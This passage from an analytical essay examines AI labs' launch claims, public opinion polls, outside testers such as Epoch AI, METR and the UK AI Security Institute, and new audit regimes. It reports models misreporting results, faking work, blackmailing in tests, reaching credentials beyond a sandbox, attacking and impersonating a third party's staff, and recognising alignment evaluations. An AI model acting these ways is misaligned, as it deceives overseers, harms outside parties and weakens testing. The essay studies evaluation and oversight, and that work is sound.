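*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a philosophical paper by LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), uses polysemy to explain how human-like words might mislead. A polysemous word has several related meanings, and many AI terms have both a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between a machine and humanity, but in practice it often means that a model scores well on some stand-in for human preferences.

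LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting" for using a word so that the audience hears its everyday meaning while the speaker can fall back on a technical one. A company can call its model a reasoning model and benefit from the impression this creates. If somebody objects that software doesn't reason, the company can reply that it only meant the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. One of their examples is a well-known paper in which Wei and colleagues called it an open question whether the network was really "reasoning", but wrote in the title that their method "Elicits Reasoning".

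LaCroix and colleagues call the ambiguity strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not the speaker intends it. This definition is fairer to researchers who sincerely believe their models reason, but it also makes the charge hard to rebut, because they can't do so by showing they were sincere.

The argument also assumes that the everyday meaning of "reasoning" is the misleading one, which was easier to accept when models mostly wrote plausible essays. Whether the word misleads people depends on what they predict from it. Someone who took it literally in 2025 and expected models to work out difficult proofs would have been right within about a year, while someone who had heard only that a model predicts the next word might have expected far too little.

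Hou and colleagues tested only part of one step in this argument, the claim that human-like words change what readers think. They didn't ask whether people believed that models think or understand, the false impression that most worries LaCroix and colleagues. Both versions of the LLM packet kept the term "large language model", which is on the philosophers' list of misleading terms. The comprehension test, apparently for both versions, also had "an in-depth reasoning process" as a correct answer, so readers of the neutral version would also have seen the word "reasoning".

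The experiment also did not test the deniability that distinguishes glosslighting from ordinary exaggeration. To test this, researchers could collect cases in which someone challenged a lab over a word and see whether the lab retreated to a narrower meaning. LaCroix and colleagues are also concerned with investors and officials, not only the public, and a word that did not sway 815 ordinary readers could still help a lab raise money.

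People may also come to see AI as human-like without being influenced by the labs' writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to seeing a face in a cloud. A chatbot's fluent replies give the impression of a mind, and knowing that it's a computer may not dispel that impression. About 89% of the participants in Hou's experiment had already used a chatbot, so eight pages of careful wording may do little to change the impression they already had.

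### Whether fear of extinction distracts people

Critics of the labs' warnings often say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content.

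The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines. The capability questions used a five-point scale and the others a ten-point scale.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
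| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. After they corrected for testing so many, only three of the results in the table were significant: both figures for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

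These ratings let people express concern about every risk at once, but legislators have limited time and must choose among them. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from present harms, but they provide little evidence about its effect on committees, newsrooms or research budgets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps needed to show that kind of institutional distraction. For instance, anyone who claims that talk of extinction has brought in investment and hype has to show that the talk caused them and that they took something away from work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk.

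### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach more people than most experiments and record what they believe in ordinary life. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with the staff of Anthropic, which published the research. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

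| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working hours they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% of hours (workers) | 75% of hours |
| Say AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

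Outsiders and Anthropic's staff largely agreed on what AI could already do. This is some evidence against the theory that publicity has led the public to overrate today's models, because outsiders should then have rated them higher than staff did. But the staff aren't a neutral standard. They chose to work at Anthropic, they benefit if it does well, and they may believe its publicity too. They also see models that the public can't use.

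The public expected much less of future AI than the staff did. The mathematical results OpenAI published that October make the staff's answer look like the better forecast, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. If many Americans are wrong about how capable AI will be in 2030, they are probably underestimating it, whereas critics of hype usually worry that people will overestimate it.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. According to the Korean summary, they interpret this to mean that the groups share a theory of the labor market but differ in their experience of AI. That is plausible, but people at a lab also hear its messages all day, and a survey like this can't separate the effect of those messages from the effect of experience with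 AI.

### Whether the warnings moved opinion

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. The figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC. The poll seems at first to show that the labs' warnings were working. Amodei had published his first call to slow down less than two weeks earlier, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a story on the poll, mentioned that even the leaders of AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

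But opinion was much the same before the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

These polls can't establish whether worry rose or fell. Pew's February poll let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was moving too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone picked one of the three speeds, so the comparable figure is 65%. That comparison shows worry falling by ten points, but it assumes that Pew's undecided respondents would have split like everyone else.

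Other polls suggest that the public has come to like AI less while using it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that use had risen, opinions had worsened and seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In June, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and that more people expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. If launch posts are meant to make the public like AI, they aren't working very well. They could be having the opposite effect, since someone who reads that a model can do a week of skilled work in an afternoon may worry about their own job.

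### Why surveys can't identify the cause

None of these polls shows that a lab's writing caused anyone's belief. They didn't record which posts people had read, and most people hear a lab's claims secondhand, often through headlines that leave out the caveats. Even if a poll found that readers of launch posts expected more from AI, they might have read the posts because they were already enthusiastic.

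At the same time, millions of people were forming opinions about AI from their own experience. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Some beliefs also match the labs' claims because the claims are true.

Most polls don't measure whether people hold false beliefs. For example, the opinion that AI is developing "too fast" is a judgment about what ought to happen, and a lab could change it by telling people something accurate.

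### Why a short experiment can miss slow effects

Experiments with random assignment can establish cause, but they usually last less than an hour. Hou and colleagues warn that human-like language could still affect people through "gradual, continued exposure", and that even small effects could matter when a message reaches very many people.

Suppose each post shifts a reader's opinion by 0.02 of a point on a five-point scale. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Hou and colleagues had about 360 for each kind of wording. Yet 50 such posts in a year could move the reader by a full point if the effects added up, though they probably wouldn't, because people forget and learn less from later posts. Nobody has measured how much of the effect would remain.

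Short experiments can also exaggerate how much a text changes readers' beliefs. Participants are paid to read several pages closely, then answer questions while the text is fresh. The Doomsday readers might have returned to their old views within a week.

### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would last six months. Researchers could randomly assign 12,000 people to receive one of four versions of a weekly newsletter. The first would contain the labs' launch posts and feature posts as published. The second would add the number of attempts, the test conditions and the exact model version beside each headline number in those posts. The third would contain outside testers' reports on the same models, and the fourth would contain technology news unrelated to AI.

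The most important change would be to ask people questions with known answers. After OpenAI's October release, for example, researchers could ask how many out of 100 such mathematics problems the model would make progress on (about nine). After Llama 4 launched, they could have asked whether developers could download the version with the high Arena rating. Researchers could then distinguish false beliefs from unwelcome opinions, and comparing the first two newsletters would show how much the missing context matters.

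The researchers would question everyone at the start, several times during the six months, and three months after the last newsletter, to see what lasted. They would have to compare whole groups, including people who never opened the newsletter, because the people who keep reading are likely to be the most interested. With 3,000 people in each group and the same assumptions as before, they could detect a difference of about 0.06 points, roughly a seventh of the Doomsday packet's effect on opinions of AI's impact on society. They would need more people if many dropped out.

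Participants would still hear about AI elsewhere, so the researchers would be measuring the effect of extra reading, not of everything the labs publish. A newsletter also leaves out the vote counts and comments that influence what people read online. To cover those, pollsters could interview a few hundred people every day and compare answers from just before and just after each launch. Other news would distort any single comparison, but it would distort the average of 20 or 30 much less. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and plans to do so regularly. That survey is large enough to build on, though one on this subject would be more convincing if someone other than a lab ran it.

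## Who can check a lab's claims

Outsiders supplied most of the corrections in the cases so far. Some needed nothing from the lab, as when Bloom read a post on X and knew what his own list meant. Others depended on the lab for access to a model, permission to publish or money. This dependence affects how far a reader can trust an outside test, even a good one.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

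Staff at Epoch AI, the institute that retested o3, design charts, write short research articles and build interactive data tools. The institute now gives some of these jobs to AI models too. The idea comes from its *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and retesting as models improve. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the institute, tried this with his own job, and the AI failed every task.

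The institute ran a larger version in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without help.

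Epoch graded the work by hand against a rubric, a checklist of what it expects from its own staff. Work that meets 13 items on a 20-item rubric scores 65%. Only a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with scores of about 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these scores don't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. The models' work on every task would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in.

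Some of the mistakes were serious. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their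 own output to better work by people.

That preference is a good reason for Epoch to grade by hand, though using a model would be much cheaper. An AI grader also shares the weaknesses of the AI worker, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 faked part of a 3D design, and a grader could catch this only by opening the project and inspecting the shapes. A model that can't reliably use the software won't do that. OpenAI found a smaller problem with GDPval, its own test of professional work. The automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

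### What this adds to a launch post

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model could analyze scientific data, generate plots and draft summaries of online research. It also reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. These claims may be true, but they don't tell a manager whether the model's work would be good enough to use. Epoch found that out for one employer in October by testing the same model and counting its failures.

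An outside tester can also compare rivals fairly. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, neither company had tested its new model against the other's, because the rival model didn't exist at the time. A customer choosing between them in September had two launch posts, each comparing a new model mostly with older ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, ran both models through the same tests.

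Hong's most quotable finding is that no model met the standard on any task. But Epoch had removed one of its original tasks, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. Epoch disclosed the removal, but a reader who sees only the main finding will think that AI can't yet take over any of the institute's work.

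The headline also omits how fast one of the models improved. Fable's average was about 17 points higher in November than its predecessor's in October, while Astra's stayed the same. The comparison is fair only if the tasks were equally hard in both rounds.

Epoch tested whether a model could replace an employee, which is much harder than helping one. If a report takes a person five hours, and a model's flawed draft takes one hour to check and two to repair, the draft fails Epoch's standard but saves two hours. The employee standard is also demanding, and somebody who would otherwise hire a contractor to study data centers might already be satisfied with Claude.

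The test is also small. If it has 11 equally weighted tasks, as in a simple average, one attempt that fails completely lowers a model's score by about nine points, so two unlucky attempts could produce the whole gap between Fable and Astra. The tasks all come from a single research institute, so the results may not apply to a law firm or a hospital, or even to another institute that prefers different charts.

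### Four outside rankings of the same two models

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on this index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch therefore found the two models level on benchmarks but 17 points apart on its own office work.

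Another outside test put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, tested models on 206 tasks they had developed with 14 specialized data companies. They chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out others, including government and real estate. They considered Astra bad at software engineering despite its overall rank.

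These rankings can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. Lee broke down Epoch's index for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and had a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A programmer choosing by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at programming.

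Outside testing doesn't stop a lab from quoting only the results that favor it. Of the four outside rankings of Fable and Astra, Anthropic could quote Epoch's office-task results and OpenAI could quote GDPx, and each would be citing a real result it had no part in producing.

### What makes a tester independent

Outside testers need access to a model before its release so they can publish their findings on the same day as the lab, when most of the news coverage appears.

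The tester also has to control the design of the test, including the tasks, the settings, the version of the model and when to stop. If the lab controls these choices, even an honest outside tester can produce a flattering result.

Freedom to publish matters most when the findings are unfavorable to the lab. If a lab can veto reports, the public may see only the favorable ones, just as it might see only the best of many private scores on the Chatbot Arena. Even the right to delay a report helps a lab, because criticism that appears a month after a launch will reach fewer people.

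Someone other than the lab should pay for testing, because a tester who needs the lab's next contract has a reason to be lenient. The pressure can also be indirect, as when a company that sells rankings needs prompt access to new models and may worry about losing it.

These requirements conflict. A tester that buys access like any other customer doesn't need the lab's permission, but it starts late and can't see the lab's internal records. Testers usually need the lab's agreement to get early access, and the lab can refuse next time. The table compares four well-known testers.

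| Tester | Access before release | Control over the design | Freedom to publish | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, from labs that cooperate | Builds many of its own tests | Publishes selected results and shares findings with labs | British taxpayers |
| METR | Often, and sometimes internal information | Designs its tests, but labs decide what it can see | Usually free, with at least one exception | Donations, plus free access to models from labs |
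| Epoch AI | Not needed for public models | Runs its own tests | Publishes most of its test records | Grants and commissions, including one from OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis | Sometimes | Combines its own tests with public benchmarks | Publishes its own rankings | Subscriptions and private testing for companies |

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has the most secure funding of the four. Within about two years it had studied more than 30 leading AI systems. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute tests models independently "before and after deployment" and that its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. This cooperation is useful because a flaw that a lab fixes before release can't hurt anyone, but it also gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. The institute is also part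 of a government that has a stake in how the industry does. Its description of its own purpose puts AI at the heart of the government's plan for economic growth.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. Accepting this condition let METR learn more about the model than it usually does.

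People can check much of Epoch AI's work. For most of the benchmarks it runs, Epoch publishes a log of each run, with the model's full responses and how each answer was scored. Visitors must prove they are human before they can see the logs, which helps keep the questions out of labs' training data. On FrontierMath, however, outsiders can see the logs for only ten public questions, so readers have to trust Epoch most on this benchmark. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which gave Epoch its clearest conflict of interest.

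Two of these testers, the AI Security Institute and Epoch, have a financial connection. According to the institute's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the institute funded Epoch to interview researchers about how soon AI would automate their work. One interview study is unlikely to influence how either tests a model, but the field is small, and its members often share funders and former colleagues. Agreement between two testers is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

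Artificial Analysis depends most on business from the industry. Its founders say nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings. They also say they sometimes test models through accounts under other names, so that a company can't secretly give them a better version than its customers get. This is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't have exposed Meta's trick with Llama 4, because Meta openly submitted a different model to the Arena.

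### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Testers who look into a lab's conduct as well as its models also depend on the people who work there. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what those people are allowed to say.

In *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, October 1, 2026), a company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that three employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The spokesperson said this had broken the trust essential to OpenAI's work. The three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were all safety researchers.

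The fired researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story from October 9, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details.

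Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. It said the researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

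OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, but gave no specifics.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. OpenAI could also have applied a vague rule strictly because it disliked what METR was learning. To judge, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had punished other people for similar breaches. OpenAI has good reason to keep some of that confidential, since it may include security details or personal information, but this leaves the public with little to rely on except the company's word.

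Whoever is right, OpenAI employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. If they say only what the company has approved, the evaluator will learn mostly what the company wants it to know. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing the rules for such conversations, including what staff may say without asking permission. Outside access continued after the dismissals. In November, Mowshowitz mentioned OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", who will presumably need frank answers from the staff around them.

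### Models that suspect a test

As with the blackmail tests, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which is a problem even for a tester with full access and no conflict of interest. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which looks for unwanted behavior such as deceiving people or getting around restrictions.

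Suppose a tester stages 500 situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and it never does. If the model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 20 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't consider that possibility. A model that misbehaved in 14% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 20 without misbehaving. The 500 clean runs therefore can't rule out a fairly high rate of misbehavior with users who never make the model suspicious.

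The 20 runs may also be unrepresentative. Scenarios that arouse no suspicion might contain little temptation, which would make the clean results even weaker evidence.

The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. If Mythos 5.2 also wonders about tests nearly all the time in ordinary use, even when helping someone with a spreadsheet, its behavior in tests may be a fair guide to its ordinary behavior. Only Anthropic and its customers have the conversations needed to check this.

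Pogorelec reported that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training, better guesses about which situations are tests, or both, and the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

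Tests of ability have less of this problem, because recognizing a test doesn't enable a model to prove a theorem that is beyond its ability. A model could deliberately underperform, which would matter in a test for dangerous skills, but Epoch's office tasks gave the models no obvious reason to do that.

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as testing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation become more important as staged tests become easier for models to recognize. They also depend much more than testing does on the lab's own records, so a tester who could once have worked with only a copy of the model now needs the company to share those records.

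### What the new audits will check

Auditors may get some of that access. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29.

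The accord is an improvement on the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, which nobody was in charge of checking. But the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place, so companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors must check. And since the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes the standards could presumably withdraw.

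Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

Epoch's graders evaluated what a model produced, whereas an auditor mostly examines what a company did. With access to internal records, an auditor could find out whether a lab ran the tests it described, ran them on the version it released, and had its safeguards working on launch day. Outsiders have rarely been able to confirm any of these.

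In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have quickly established whether OpenAI had put the extra safeguards in place, but not what the disputed wording of its framework required. The Illinois law resembles California's, so auditors will presumably check each company against its own framework. A lab could then pass by fully following a weak framework, or fail by falling short of an ambitious one.

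These audits probably won't cover most of the claims in a launch post, just as the laws on false statements don't cover many of them. But some would be simple to include. An auditor could confirm how many attempts were behind a headline figure without revealing the prompts or the unsuccessful work, so readers would have that count from someone other than the lab.

The labs will also choose and pay the people who check them. Companies do the same with their financial auditors, and the system mostly works, but it has failed badly. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit services, and Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. The United States then created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. AI auditing has no comparable body yet.

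Outside checking also requires ways to tell which auditors are competent. A good auditor has to be able to contain a model as well as question the company that made it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, an outside company. During an alignment evaluation, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated staff, though they accessed no private data. The evaluation did in a sense reveal how the agents behave, but they targeted an organization that had no part in it.

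The pace of releases is another difficulty. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, then Fable 5.1, and then Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, an annual audit would cover several models, some of them out of date before the auditor finished, and it would not cover a new model on the day it launched. It could still help people judge the launch post by showing whether the company usually keeps its word.
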